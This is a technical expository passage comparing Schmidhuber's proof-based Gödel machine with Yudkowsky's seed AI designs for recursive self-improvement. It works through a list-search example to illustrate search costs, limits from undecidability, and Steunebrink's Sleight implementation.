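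In the Gödel machine, a single inequality covers a change to the problem solver, a change to the code that searches for such changes, and every further change that follows from either. Even a change to the utility function has to pass this test under the current utility function. Schmidhuber therefore claims that all meta-levels collapse into one, whereas his 1987 design stacked one level of evolution on another.

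The claim applies to the total, not to every later step. A rewrite that gains 50 units still passes if it leads to a later mistake that loses 10. The proof is also difficult because the machine must reason about what its rewritten self will prove and do. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which casts doubt on how much the machine can establish about its rewritten self.

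### A target theorem for the list search

Suppose a Gödel machine divides its time equally between its problem solver and its searcher, and the solver has the job with the slow list search. The job needs 10⁹ solver steps, so without a rewrite it ends at step 2 × 10⁹. The only reward arrives when the job is done and equals 1 divided by the number of steps taken. Schmidhuber chose a reward of this form for a machine that must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) as quickly as possible.

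At step 8 × 10⁸, with 40% of the job complete, a proof technique places an installer for the faster routine in switchprog. To reach the target theorem, it has to establish several things about the code:

- The new routine returns the same answers as the old one on every list that can come up in the rest of the job.
- It needs half as many steps.
- The installer replaces the old routine and leaves everything else intact. It then resets switchbit to 0 and returns control to the program at the point where it stopped.

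These statements describe what programs do, and the technique can derive them from the hardware axioms and the text of both routines. The reward axioms imply that finishing earlier is worth more.

The technique must still compare the switch with further search. If the machine keeps its old code, it might find the same routine again, or a rewrite that makes the whole job ten times faster. But the new code has the same searcher with the same share of the time, so it can look for the tenfold speedup too, and it has lost only the 10⁴ steps spent on installation. If the technique can prove that the later search will do as well in the new code as in the old, the faster routine makes switching the better choice. That proof may take some work, because the searcher will be reasoning about slightly different code at slightly different times, and a proof about the old code may not apply.

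The technique therefore does not need to calculate either utility. Future discoveries affect both, and if the effects are equal, they can be left out of the comparison. The other estimates can be very rough. The old program would need another 1.2 × 10⁹ steps, and the replacement would save 15% of them, or 1.8 × 10⁸. Since installation takes only 10⁴ steps, the technique only needs to prove that the old program has more than about 67,000 steps left, the point at which the savings would equal the installation time.

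A different rewrite deletes the searcher and gives all the time to the solver. The remaining 6 × 10⁸ steps of solver time would then take 6 × 10⁸ steps of the machine's life instead of twice that, and the job would end at step 1.4 × 10⁹. With the faster list search alone, it would end later, at about step 1.82 × 10⁹, but the target theorem for deleting the searcher may be far harder to prove. The new code has no searcher, so the value of what the searcher might still find counts only in favor of keeping the old code. If the old searcher would soon have found the tenfold speedup, the machine could have finished at about step 0.92 × 10⁹ while still spending half its time on proofs. The proof must therefore show that the searcher is unlikely to find anything so good.

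Deleting the searcher also prevents the machine from making any later rewrites by proof. If the machine installs the faster routine and keeps the searcher, it can still give the solver more time, or all of it, once it has proved that this is worthwhile. Schmidhuber expected most rewrites to keep the search for proofs and only speed up some of its subroutines or change the order in which it tries techniques. But he allowed that the machine may delete most of its software, including the searcher, if the best possible behaviour is to repeat one rewarding action forever.

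The target theorem does not limit the kind of change a rewrite can make. The machine might add useful theorems to its axioms to avoid deriving them again. It might also change the solver so that it performs experiments. Such a change can be right even if the results later favour the old behaviour, because the machine has to judge it by what it can expect beforehand. Schmidhuber also imagined a machine with a 100-year life that spends 10 years building faster hardware. If it earned nothing during those 10 years and a steady reward otherwise, the new hardware would have to raise its rate of reward by more than 11% to be worth building.

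### Hardware that makes mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the hardware does exactly what the axioms describe, but real hardware makes errors. A fault could corrupt a line of a proof, or change switchbit from 0 to 1 without a proof. If each operation has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, a search of a billion operations has a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

Schmidhuber therefore proposed a probabilistic Gödel machine and suggested that it may be the most realistic kind. Its axioms give the probability of each possible next state, whereas the original axioms specify a single next state. The expected value in the utility function then averages over hardware faults as well as events in the environment. Theorems in such a machine are at best true with some probability, and the proof verifier must take this into account.

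The change also removes some of the danger of inconsistency. Suppose an axiom implies that an input will be 0, and state2theorem then records a 1. The proof now contains a contradiction, from which any target theorem follows. If the axiom implies only that the input will be 0 with probability 0.999, a 1 is unlikely but does not contradict the axiom.

Schmidhuber left open how probable a target theorem must be before the machine acts on it. One natural answer is to include the risk of error in the expected utility, so that the required probability depends on how much the machine could gain or lose. Suppose that a mistaken rewrite of the list search would ruin the job and earn nothing, and that further proof search would add nothing whether or not the machine makes the rewrite. When the job is 40% complete, a sound rewrite would cut the total time from 2 × 10⁹ steps to about 1.82 × 10⁹, so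 the machine should accept it if the probability that it is sound exceeds 91%. When the job is 99.99% complete, the same rewrite would save only 20,000 steps after installation, so the machine should accept it only if that probability exceeds 99.999%.

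## How a seed AI is meant to improve itself

A seed AI is supposed to improve a piece of code, such as a list search, by starting from the code's purpose, whereas a Gödel machine can speed up the code without representing what it is for. Yudkowsky described the seed AI's method in words rather than as an algorithm, and his account changed between 1998 and 2002. The fullest version is in the last part of "Levels of Organization", where he defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Because this definition concerns what the program is built to do eventually, a program can fit it while human programmers still do nearly all the work.

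### From the purpose of thinking to lines of code

A mature seed AI would link three bodies of knowledge:

1. an abstract understanding of intelligence, including what thinking is for and what makes it better or worse
2. introspective knowledge of its own thinking, such as which mental processes it uses and with what results
3. knowledge of the source code and stored data that carry out those processes.

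With these links, the AI could trace a weakness in its thinking to the code responsible. It might find that it often misses useful analogies because a slow search routine delays its recall of concepts. After designing a new routine, it could follow the links in the other direction to predict how the change would affect recall, then analogies, and finally its overall intelligence.

Yudkowsky called this "holonic understanding", which means understanding a system on several levels at once, seeing each part both as made of smaller parts and as contributing to a larger whole. Someone who understands the heart this way knows how its muscle and valves work and also that it delivers the oxygen the body needs to live.

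"Levels of Organization" illustrates introspective knowledge with an imaginary AI called Aisa. Aisa can detect when it uses a heuristic, or rule of thumb. By noticing when it tends to use the heuristic and what usually follows, it learns to predict both. If it finds that giving more computing power to some process produces useful thoughts in certain situations, it can deliberately give that process more power in those situations. Yudkowsky distinguished four increasingly demanding links between a mental model and the thing it represents. The model may reflect the thing, predict it, help the AI choose between possible futures, or let the AI reason backward from a desired result to the actions that would produce it. Self-improvement needs the fourth link, but Aisa can reach it for its own heuristics without reading any source code.

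The earlier texts describe how understanding might extend to code. When someone on a mailing list asked in late 1999 what it would mean for a program to "understand", Yudkowsky pointed him to a section of the 1998 design on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, explained these as the four abilities that a module gives the AI in its field. For a module that deals with code, and for the list search in particular, they would work roughly as follows:

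- **Represent:** data structures mirror the elements of the program, such as the loop and the list it runs through.
- **Notice:** small routines attach simple facts to these structures, for example that the loop stops at the first match.
- **Understand:** the AI connects the facts with goals, so that the loop counts as a means of finding an entry.
- **Invent:** the AI starts from the goal of finding an entry and designs something that achieves it.

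The AI "understands" a piece of code when it has connected facts about the code with the goals that the code serves. The connection can be wrong, and the scheme has nothing like the Gödel machine's rules of inference, which keep invalid steps out of a proof. The AI would not have to discover every connection itself, because programmers were meant to explain everything about the AI in a form it could use, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the whole design.

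### Four stages of self-understanding

"Levels of Organization" divides the growth of holonic understanding into four stages, which Yudkowsky called epochs. To apply them to the list search, suppose the slow routine looks for concepts in the AI's memory. It checks the list's 1,000 entries one by one until it finds a match, which takes about 500 comparisons on average.

At the first stage, the AI can transform code without changing the algorithm. Optimizing compilers, which turn source code into fast machine code, already do this, and Yudkowsky did not count it as real understanding. If the routine recalculates the length of the list before every comparison, the AI can make it calculate the length once and store the result. The routine still checks the same entries in the same order. If the change cuts the routine's time by a tenth, the whole job takes 3% less time. Such a change is safe if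 the fixed rules that produce it preserve what the program computes.

At the second stage, the AI can change the algorithm itself, guided by simple beliefs about what the code is for. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, which a programmer can build as an array or as a chain of linked items. An AI at this stage would recognise what the two versions have in common. In 2002, he thought no existing AI could work this out on its own.

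The second-stage AI would recognise that the list search exists to find a concept by its name. If the list is in alphabetical order, the AI could switch to binary search, which looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. This takes at most 10 comparisons for 1,000 entries. But the AI has to be right about the search's purpose. If two entries have the same name, the old routine always returns the earlier one, but binary search may return the later one. An AI that overlooks this could break any code that relies on getting the earlier entry.

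An AI at the third stage can connect algorithms with simple internal measures of usefulness. Yudkowsky mentioned two, how quickly a concept comes to mind and how useful the returned concept is. In theory, these let the AI invent and test new algorithms. Suppose it finds that 80% of its searches are for the same 20 concepts. Moving these to the front of the list cuts the average search from about 500 comparisons to about 110. The AI might also accept the first concept that is good enough instead of requiring an exact match. That would change the answers, and the AI could only tell whether the change mattered by using the second measure.

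Yudkowsky stressed that an AI able to invent algorithms will not necessarily invent good ones. For example, if the AI already uses binary search, moving the 20 popular concepts to the front is a mistake. Binary search relies on the alphabetical order that this move destroys, so the AI would have to go back to checking entries one by one, which takes 110 comparisons instead of 10.

At the fourth stage, the AI first has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, linked down to source code and data. It could then invent a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way and fit it into the rest of the system. In the list search example, it could examine why it searches the list at all. If most searches serve to find analogies for new problems, it might design a process that links related concepts as soon as it learns them. It could then remove the search routine, saving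 any of the routine's 3 × 10⁸ steps that the new process did not need. The main effect, though, would be on the quality of the AI's thinking, which a step count does not measure. Yudkowsky warned that here too the invention might not be better than what it replaces.

Each later stage lets an AI conceive of more kinds of changes, and so make more kinds of mistakes. A first-stage program can waste effort on trivial speedups, and by the fourth stage an AI with poor judgement can also replace a good way of thinking with a bad one.

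### A sense for code

People read programs line by line. "Levels of Organization" compares a human programmer to a painter who lacks both sight and the part of the brain that processes it, and has to place one pixel at a time. Yudkowsky blamed this handicap for the fragility of human programs. He proposed giving a seed AI a "codic" modality, a sense that would process code as vision processes light.

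The idea was part of Yudkowsky's plans by June 1999, when someone asked whether the AI would need a simulated world to live in. He replied that AIs need a sensory environment but already have one in code. He drew on the work of David Marr, a vision researcher who had described how a flat image becomes a three-dimensional scene in steps, each extracting higher-level features than the last. Marr called the intermediate result a "2½-D" world. Yudkowsky wanted the equivalent for programs, with layers of features between the individual instructions and the program's overall purpose.

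Yudkowsky (2000) explained the proposal in *What is a codic cortex?* with a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human reader works out what each line does and builds an argument that the lines together play the game. The argument can easily be wrong, and unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how the code corresponds to its purpose. An AI with a codic modality would perceive the code and its higher-level features together, up to the limits of its working memory. Code that follows a reference without checking whether it points to anything would stand out to the AI as an edge does in an image.

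He suggested that the AI could build such a perception by simulating each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give it a statistical picture of what the line does. For the list search, the AI might find that the number of comparisons rises with the position of the entry and that the routine never alters the list. Such a picture helps in forming ideas about a program, but it can miss rare faults. If a routine fails on one input in 10,000, a thousand random inputs have only about a 10% chance of revealing the failure. The target theorem for the same routine, however, has to cover every list that can come up.

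The codic modality would perceive features of code, not write code or turn goals into designs. Yudkowsky compared this to seeing the edge of a knife before thinking about how to use its sharpness. An AI might similarly perceive that a program is modular without having modularity as a goal. It would have to form concepts about the code and connect them with an abstract idea, such as tic-tac-toe, before it could picture new code that fits the idea. A sensory modality would be helpless without a larger mind around it, so Yudkowsky did not count the chess computer Deep Blue, which played well on its own, as having a sense for chess. As he understood its design, Deep Blue also did not notice features that recurred across the positions it searched.

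In "Levels of Organization", Yudkowsky proposed that the sensory modality for code might handle everything from a simplified teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own hardware. An AI with this modality might program better than people before its general intelligence reached human level. *The Plan to Singularity* had also proposed an earlier use, as an intelligent debugger for human programmers. These texts do not report a working prototype. A later forum post, *Sensory modality for code*, still treated the meaning of the phrase as an open question. It started from the simpler case of a camera that tracks the ball and the players in robot soccer.

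### The objection to unintelligent design-and-test

A program could also improve itself without understanding anything, by trying changes and keeping those that work. Yudkowsky described biological evolution as the extreme case of this method, "design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". Mutations are random changes at the lowest level of organization. Selection tests only the whole organism, and it responds only to conditions that have already occurred, without any reasoning about which may change. The success-story algorithm shares this last limitation, although Yudkowsky was not discussing it.

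The method is weakest at finding changes that help only in combination. According to Yudkowsky, evolution finds a thousand separate optimizations far more easily than two changes that are beneficial together but harmful apart. His example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a redundant word to a new amino acid would extend the range of possible proteins, but it would also disrupt every gene that uses the word unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

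The list search presents the same difficulty if the list is not yet in alphabetical order. Binary search alone would return wrong answers, and sorting the list alone would take time and bring no benefit, because the old routine checks every entry anyway. A program that tests one change at a time rejects both. It could test changes in pairs, but 1,000 possible changes form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A designer who knows why binary search needs a sorted list makes both changes together.

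Yudkowsky saw some value in blind search. He considered directed evolution, applied to separate subtasks with clear measures of performance, a somewhat larger step than an optimizing compiler. But he thought a project to build an AI would have a better tool in whatever intelligence the AI already had. An AI at the third stage of self-understanding is still supposed to test the algorithms it invents. Its understanding improves the candidates it comes up with, but doesn't by itself determine which ones it should keep.

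Yudkowsky acknowledged a chicken-and-egg limit, since a seed AI would use its intelligence to improve itself but would have little of it early on. A young AI could understand only small parts of itself, and programmers would need to explain what those parts were for and supply clear performance measures. He thought the work could still be worthwhile because people get bored making small adjustments and programs don't. Optimizing compilers succeed for the same reason. A person can sometimes improve on a compiler's output for a short piece of code, but hardly anyone would do so for a whole program.

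### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky analysed self-improving processes by separating the improver from the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the material grows, and each addition to the material makes further additions easier. His main example is human culture, in which knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge but their brains have hardly changed. He also classed the evolution of human ancestors as weak self-improvement, because adaptations for language and intelligence favoured further ones while evolution itself did not become smarter.

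Self-improvement is strong when the changes a program makes also improve the part of the program that makes them. A fixed optimizer that builds up a library of fast routines is weakly self-improving, even if the routines build on one another. It becomes strongly self-improving when its own code uses those routines.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, had already described this feedback with three quantities: intelligence, computing power, and efficiency, meaning how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. More intelligence lets the AI optimize its code better, which raises efficiency and so adds more intelligence. In a simplified version, each gain in intelligence leads to another gain r times as large. An initial gain g then produces a total of

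g + rg + r²g + r³g + … = g / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

An initial gain of 10 units grows to 20 if r is 0.5 and to 100 if r is 0.9. In both cases the gains shrink toward zero, and Yudkowsky would say that the AI has reached a bottleneck. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and the AI has passed what he called the Transcend Point. In practice r would change as the AI did, and the hardware would also impose limits. The essay gives no unit for intelligence and no estimate of how much one gain adds to the next, so it can describe the possible outcomes but not predict which would occur.

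By 2002 Yudkowsky was describing self-improvement as a ladder and asking whether an AI that climbs one rung can see enough new improvements to reach the next. He described four kinds of program. The simplest applies a fixed set of routines until it has used up every opportunity they can find. Another finds more improvements when given more computing power, but steady gains require exponentially more of it. A more advanced AI can always see some improvements to make, but only its programmers can open up new kinds. The most advanced AI's changes to itself sometimes make it smart enough to see possibilities it could not see before.

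"Levels of Organization" also explains why the feedback would start slowly. Once the AI has improved a component, a later gain in intelligence may allow it to improve that component again, but this second round need not make a third possible. If the AI has worked on only a few small parts, the effect will be minor compared with what the programmers contribute. Yudkowsky therefore warned against predicting exponential growth by analogy with human culture. Strong self-improvement would begin with a very weak improver, so it might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

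Yudkowsky also considered it an unlikely coincidence for progress to stop at exactly the human level. The AI researcher J. S. Hall pointed out a gap in arguments of this type. Even if people can build an AI that equals them, and that AI can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit, since each builder may only match the one before. Yudkowsky's argument makes a long stop at the human level seem improbable, but leaves open how far beyond that level an AI could go.

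### From understanding architecture to general intelligence

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected the decisive step to be the AI's understanding of its own architecture, the overall organization of its program. With that understanding, an AI could write new abilities for itself or design a better AI, rather than only optimize its optimizers. He cited Lenat's program EURISKO, which could not program new domains for itself, as an example of a program that got stuck at this point. He thought an AI that got past it would "go all the way", but he called this a guess and conceded that a shortage of computing power might hold an AI at about the human level for years.

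Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, which he revised until 2001, added an intermediate step. A self-optimizing compiler would translate machine code into readable source code and back, so that the AI could understand and optimize every part of its own program. Yudkowsky did not expect this to be enough. He thought it would probably produce a superbly optimized version of the existing design, because a new design would also need a spark of creativity. He still called self-invention "only a short step up" from full self-understanding. He argued that a search through all possible designs would in theory find innovations, so a self-modifying mind that understands search should be able to find them in practice. This argument is weak because a program of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible versions, and understanding search in general is not enough for the AI to know which of them to ignore.

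The emphasis was already shifting by May 2000, when Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published* presented the revised design as a paper on building a general intelligence, along with the specific issues raised by self-modification. In the 2002 paper, he explicitly put general intelligence first, calling recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He treated an AI trying to understand itself as one case of an AI trying to understand any complicated system. He argued that a program without significant intelligence would remain at the level of an optimizing compiler, no matter how much access it had to its own code.

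Yudkowsky allowed one exception, which was that a self-improving program might in theory produce general intelligence without having any, as evolution did. He found this possibility disturbing because he saw no way to give such a program anything like human moral concerns.

The change makes the theory more plausible but harder to use as a specification. Understanding a program's architecture is a fairly definite task, and the 1998 texts at least suggested what an AI would have to learn before it could begin improving itself. In the 2002 version, the quality of each rewrite depends on the AI's general ability to reason, so the theory cannot explain how the AI chooses good rewrites more precisely than it explains general intelligence.

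### What decides whether a rewrite stays

A seed AI can test a rewrite in several ways, each of them partial. Programmers supply performance measures for the small parts that a young AI can handle, and a more advanced AI has its own measures of speed and usefulness. These work as long as they agree. But suppose a new way of searching memory takes half as long and returns the most useful concept in only 90% of the cases where the old one did. The AI would have to know how much a missed concept harms the rest of its thinking, and neither measure provides that information. A Gödel machine would compare the two versions by a single utility function, although it might be unable to prove which was better.

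*The Plan to Singularity* comes closest to a general acceptance test. The programmers would give the AI the goal of "better thinking", which means representing, predicting and manipulating reality better. The AI would evaluate designs for a mind by how well they served this goal. Yudkowsky called the ideal measurable, but he did not explain how to weigh the three abilities against one another, for example if a rewrite improved the AI's predictions but made it slower to act on them. The plan also doesn't say how sure the AI must be before it replaces part of itself, and an acceptance test would need rules for what evidence is enough.

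For large changes, it is in effect the programmers who judge whether the AI has improved. During most of the development that Yudkowsky described, they make the more important improvements and direct the project. In the plan's final step, they watch for a rewrite that brings much greater creativity and flashes of smartness, and then move the AI to more powerful hardware. Their judgement is useful only while they can follow what the AI is doing. "Levels of Organization" ends its list of stages while programmers still contribute slightly more than the AI, although it acknowledges that later stages would follow. In those, the AI would have to judge changes on its own, including changes to the abilities it uses for judging.

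In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) dealt with the related question of how to design benevolent goals. He later made self-modification the subject of a long-term research programme. He wanted a formal theory of how a mind could change itself deterministically and precisely, including the part that makes the changes.

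## What each method costs and where it stops

Schmidhuber specified the Gödel machine's first proof searcher in enough detail to estimate how long it would run. Yudkowsky's descriptions of seed AI don't allow such an estimate, because he leaves the main work to an intelligence that the programmers have yet to build.

### Sharing time among proof techniques

Schmidhuber called the searcher's method bias-optimal proof search. The bias is a probability distribution P, chosen in advance, that gives each proof technique w a share P(w) of the search time. If techniques consist of instructions from a set of K, and l(w) is the number of instructions in w, a simple choice is

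P(w) = K^(−l(w))

Each extra instruction divides a technique's share by K. The shares can't add up to more than 1 because the techniques are self-delimiting, meaning that no complete technique is the beginning of another.

The search runs in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i it does the following:

1. It selects every technique for which P(w) is at least 2^(−i).
2. It runs each one until the technique halts, makes an error or has used 2^i · P(w) steps.
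3. It undoes whatever the technique wrote in temporary storage and goes on to the next.

All the techniques together use at most 2^i steps in phase i. A technique w that needs f steps to write its proof succeeds in the first phase that allows it f steps. Including all earlier phases, the search takes fewer than 4f/P(w) steps, not counting the time for undoing.

Suppose the shortest successful technique has 12 instructions from a set of 10, and needs 10^6 steps. Its share is 10^(−12), so the search takes about 10^18 steps, or 32 years at 10^9 steps a second. Phase 59 allows the technique only about 576,000 steps. Phase 60 allows it 1.15 million, which is enough, but that phase may not end until year 73. The result depends heavily on the length of the technique and the size of the instruction set:

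| Technique (10^6 steps each) | P(w) | f/P(w) | Time at 10^9 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 instructions from 10 | 10^(−3) | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 12 instructions from 10 | 10^(−12) | 10^18 | 32 years |
| 15 instructions from 10 | 10^(−15) | 10^21 | 32,000 years |
| 12 instructions from 50 | 4 × 10^(−21) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 8 billion years |

With the smaller instruction set, a computer a thousand times faster could afford only three more instructions.

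The job with the slow list search needs 10^9 solver steps. If the searcher gets as much time as the solver, it also has 10^9 steps before the job ends, enough for a technique of about three instructions. That technique would have to produce both the faster routine and the proof. Three instructions would hardly be enough even to copy the old routine from storage and edit the copy, so the machine would almost certainly finish the job with the slow routine.

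Given any limit on total time, a bias-optimal searcher finds every solution that can run within the share of that limit its bias assigns to the solution. An n-bias-optimal searcher may need n times as long. This guarantee holds even when the bias is poor, so the search can still be slow. If P gave each of the 12 instructions a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/10, the technique's share would be 1/4,096 and the search would take about 4 seconds instead of 32 years.

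Schmidhuber proposed that the searcher improve its bias after its first success, using his earlier Optimal Ordered Problem Solver. This method freezes the successful technique, so that later techniques can copy or call it but not overwrite it. It then devotes half the search time to techniques that begin with the most recently frozen one and half to fresh ones. Suppose the next proof needs the same 12 instructions followed by three new ones, and again takes 10^6 steps. A search from scratch would take about 32,000 years, but the search among extensions would take about 2 seconds. If the frozen technique is useless for the new problem, the loss is limited because the method is 8-bias-optimal. In Schmidhuber's experiments with ordinary program search, reusing earlier solutions made the search about 1,000 times faster. The method doesn't shorten the search for the first proof, and it works afterwards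 only if the first rewrite has left the searcher in place.

### The constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods

Computer scientists often compare algorithms by how their running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. They write O(f(k)) for any running time that is at most a constant times f(k). The Gödel machine's initial searcher is optimal by this standard. If some technique can prove statements of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the searcher can prove them in O(f(k)) steps. The constant, about 1/P(w), is the same for easy and hard statements, so the notation leaves out the factor of 10^12 in the 32-year example.

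Levin's universal search, from which Schmidhuber took the phases, has the same constant. Schmidhuber estimated that this constant typically hides a slowdown by a factor of far more than 10^1000. Even a short solution, with 1,000 instructions drawn from a set of 10, can produce a slowdown of 10^1000.

Hutter designed two methods that also search for proofs. The first, HSEARCH, solves any well-defined problem. It goes through proofs in order of size, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time, and meanwhile spends most of its time running the program with the best time bound so far. Its running time is that of the fastest provably correct program multiplied by a factor barely above 1, plus a constant that includes the proof search and depends on the problem but not on the input. If that constant were 10^18 steps, it would add 0.1% to a calculation of 10^21 steps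 but make one of 10^9 steps a billion times longer.

Hutter's AIXI(t,l) is for a learner that acts in an unknown environment. During set-up, it examines all proofs of up to L bits to find programs that provably never overestimate their expected future reward. It keeps those that are at most l bits long and limits each to t steps per action. Before each action, it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. The set-up takes on the order of L · 2^L steps, and each action t · 2^l. With L at 1,000, the set-up needs about 10^304 steps. Even if l is only 100, the size of about 12 letters of text, and t is 1,000, one action takes about 10^33 steps, or 4 × 10^16 years at 10^9 steps a second.

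| Method | Main cost | Can it speed up its own search? |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's universal search | f/P(w) | No |
| HSEARCH | A factor just above 1, plus a large constant for each problem | No |
| AIXI(t,l) | L · 2^L once, then t · 2^l for each action | No |
| Gödel machine with its initial searcher | f/P(w) for the first rewrite | Yes, if it can prove that this is useful |

Schmidhuber argues that because a Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof searcher, it can prove that a constant overhead is avoidable and then avoid it. It also has less to prove than HSEARCH, which must prove a program correct for every possible input before accepting it. To replace a list search, for example, a Gödel machine only needs to consider how the new one performs on the lists it will encounter.

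However, the initial searcher must find the first of these savings at its original speed. Schmidhuber wrote that the limits of O()-optimality need not matter once the machine has carried out a useful rewrite "after some initial fraction" of its life. For the technique of 12 instructions, that initial period is at least 32 years, and for one of 1,000 it exceeds the life of any physical machine. Designers can shorten the wait by supplying a better bias, or axioms from which a useful rewrite follows quickly, but then people have done part of the search. Yampolskiy counted the Gödel machine among the variants of brute-force search, which he called optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. This description fits the initial searcher but need not fit a later, rewritten one, if the machine ever produces one.

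### Improvements that have no proof

Even with unlimited computation, a Gödel machine would miss some useful rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, cannot prove some true statements. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness its formal system cannot prove.

Suppose a program contains a routine that tests the even numbers in order, from 4 upward, and raises an alarm if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the alarm will never sound, and deleting the routine saves time. But if the conjecture is true and does not follow from the machine's axioms, the machine can never prove it. A machine with a limited life needs to prove only the cases that the routine would reach. It can check them one by one, but unless it finds a shorter argument, it will do all the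 work that deleting the routine was meant to save.

Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs compute, implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible replacement whether it always gives the same answers as the old list search. Schmidhuber conceded that by the theorem's strict standard only trivial improvements may be provable. He replied that scientists prove many theorems about programs that are trivial in Rice's sense but that nobody regards as trivial, and that infinite sets of functions matter little to a machine that will meet a limited number of events. The reply is partly right, because Rice's theorem only excludes a single method that works for all programs, and the proof for one particular pair of routines may be easy. But a limited number of cases can still be too many to check. A list of 1,000 different entries can be in more than 10^2567 orders, so the machine would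 still need a general argument about lists.

Blum's speed-up theorem states that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. A machine working on one of these problems could never reach a best version of itself. This limit too may have no practical effect, since the exceptions may include every input the machine will ever receive.

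Schmidhuber's general reply was that these restrictions should not worry anyone, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". People usually don't know in advance whether a program can be improved, so they do research to find out, and a Gödel machine could do that research itself.

The reply holds for a person who also insists on proof and starts from the same axioms. Most programmers do neither. They install a faster list search because it passed some tests or because similar routines have worked before, and they undo the change if it causes trouble. The success-story algorithm can also keep a useful change that nobody could prove useful. Schmidhuber himself noted that people seem to handle uncertainty with a system quite different from standard logic and expected values, which further weakens the comparison.

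A Gödel machine has a partial way around the problem, because it maximizes expected utility and can therefore prove that an experiment is worth trying. Suppose it could run a doubtful new routine beside the old one for 10^7 steps, and that this trial would reveal any fault. At the start of the job, a working replacement would save about 1.5 × 10^8 steps, so the trial is worthwhile if the routine has more than about a 7% chance of working. The machine can prove that the trial is worthwhile without proving that the routine works. A programmer could run the trial on a hunch about that chance, but the machine first needs an axiom, or a theorem from other axioms, that puts it above 7%.

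In practice, a Gödel machine misses more rewrites because it lacks time than because of undecidability. Schmidhuber acknowledged that a realistic machine cannot benefit from an improvement unless it can prove the improvement useful within its own time and storage, even if a proof exists.

### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, tried to turn the design into a working program. By 2011 he and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, that could run a first implementation in self-referential code. Their chapter "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), deals mainly with what a program must be able to see and change in itself while it is running.

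Schmidhuber's original utility function adds up rewards over time steps, but a programmer has to connect those steps with actual code. The chapter does so with a continuation, a standard notion in programming that represents what a program will do next. If the next instruction is certain to lead from state s and continuation c to s′ and c′, the utility is, in simplified form,

u(s, c) = E[ r(s) ] + u(s′, c′)

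The formula adds the expected reward in the present state to the same calculation for the state after the next instruction. The sum ends when the continuation is empty, because the machine's life is then over. If an instruction can have several results, the formula averages over them. The target theorem compares two continuations, one that waits until time t and runs the rewrite, and one that keeps running the present program.

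This definition is precise, but applying it directly would take as long as running the program. For the list search job, it would produce a sum of more than a billion terms, most of them zero. A useful proof has to cover all the repetitions of a loop with one general statement, which the proof searcher has to find.

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink said he considered one technical problem solved, which was how to let a program inspect and modify itself at any moment. His system, Sleight, consists of a virtual machine and a compiler that translates the programming language Scheme into code for it. A program running on Sleight can read and change its own source code, its variables and its call stack, the record of which procedures are waiting for others to finish. Sleight divides its operation into very small blocks and can be interrupted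 between any two, which gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect itself on an average desktop computer. Sleight can also run several processes side by side, which a Gödel machine needs for its solver and searcher. A process can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

Earlier systems let programs inspect the interpreter that runs them, and this was sometimes pictured as a tower of interpreters, each running the one below. In practice, the tower has to end in a top interpreter that no program can inspect. Steunebrink also objected to the infinite tower on theoretical grounds, because the meaning of the whole system would be circular or have no foundation. Sleight has one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. It goes up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and goes down by putting the present state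 on the stack. Steunebrink called the result a "reflective bungalow". This helps a Gödel machine because its hardware axioms need a fixed set of rules for what each instruction does, and a single interpreter has only one set to describe.

The reasoning part was not finished. In 2013 Steunebrink was still working on encoding Sleight's rules of operation within a program that Sleight itself would run, the equivalent of writing the hardware axioms. He described the rules as extremely simple but saw possible theoretical hurdles, including Löb's theorem. He had yet to find out how well existing automated theorem provers would work for this. They are normally designed to reason about something that doesn't change, but here they would have to reason about a system that includes the prover itself, running with limited resources. He did not report that the system had proved a target theorem or justified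 a rewrite.

In *Introduction*, Wang and Goertzel fairly described the contribution to their volume as a formal model that is optimal under certain assumptions. Sleight showed that a program can have the access to itself that a Gödel machine needs, but it did not test how much computation the proof search would take. Steunebrink was not too optimistic about programming an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting for results, and he was also working on a system that would grow under supervision.

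### The weak start of a seed AI

A seed AI that understands its own code avoids searching through millions of useless techniques, but it needs intelligence to gain that understanding. Yudkowsky conceded that a young AI would have little intelligence, and answered that programmers would do most of the early work. According to Yampolskiy, some critics went further and called the problem a "Catch 22", arguing that recursive self-improvement needs abilities beyond the human level before it can begin. That is too strong as a general claim, because an AI with modest abilities can speed up parts of its code, as optimizing compilers do, although it is difficult to keep making improvements.

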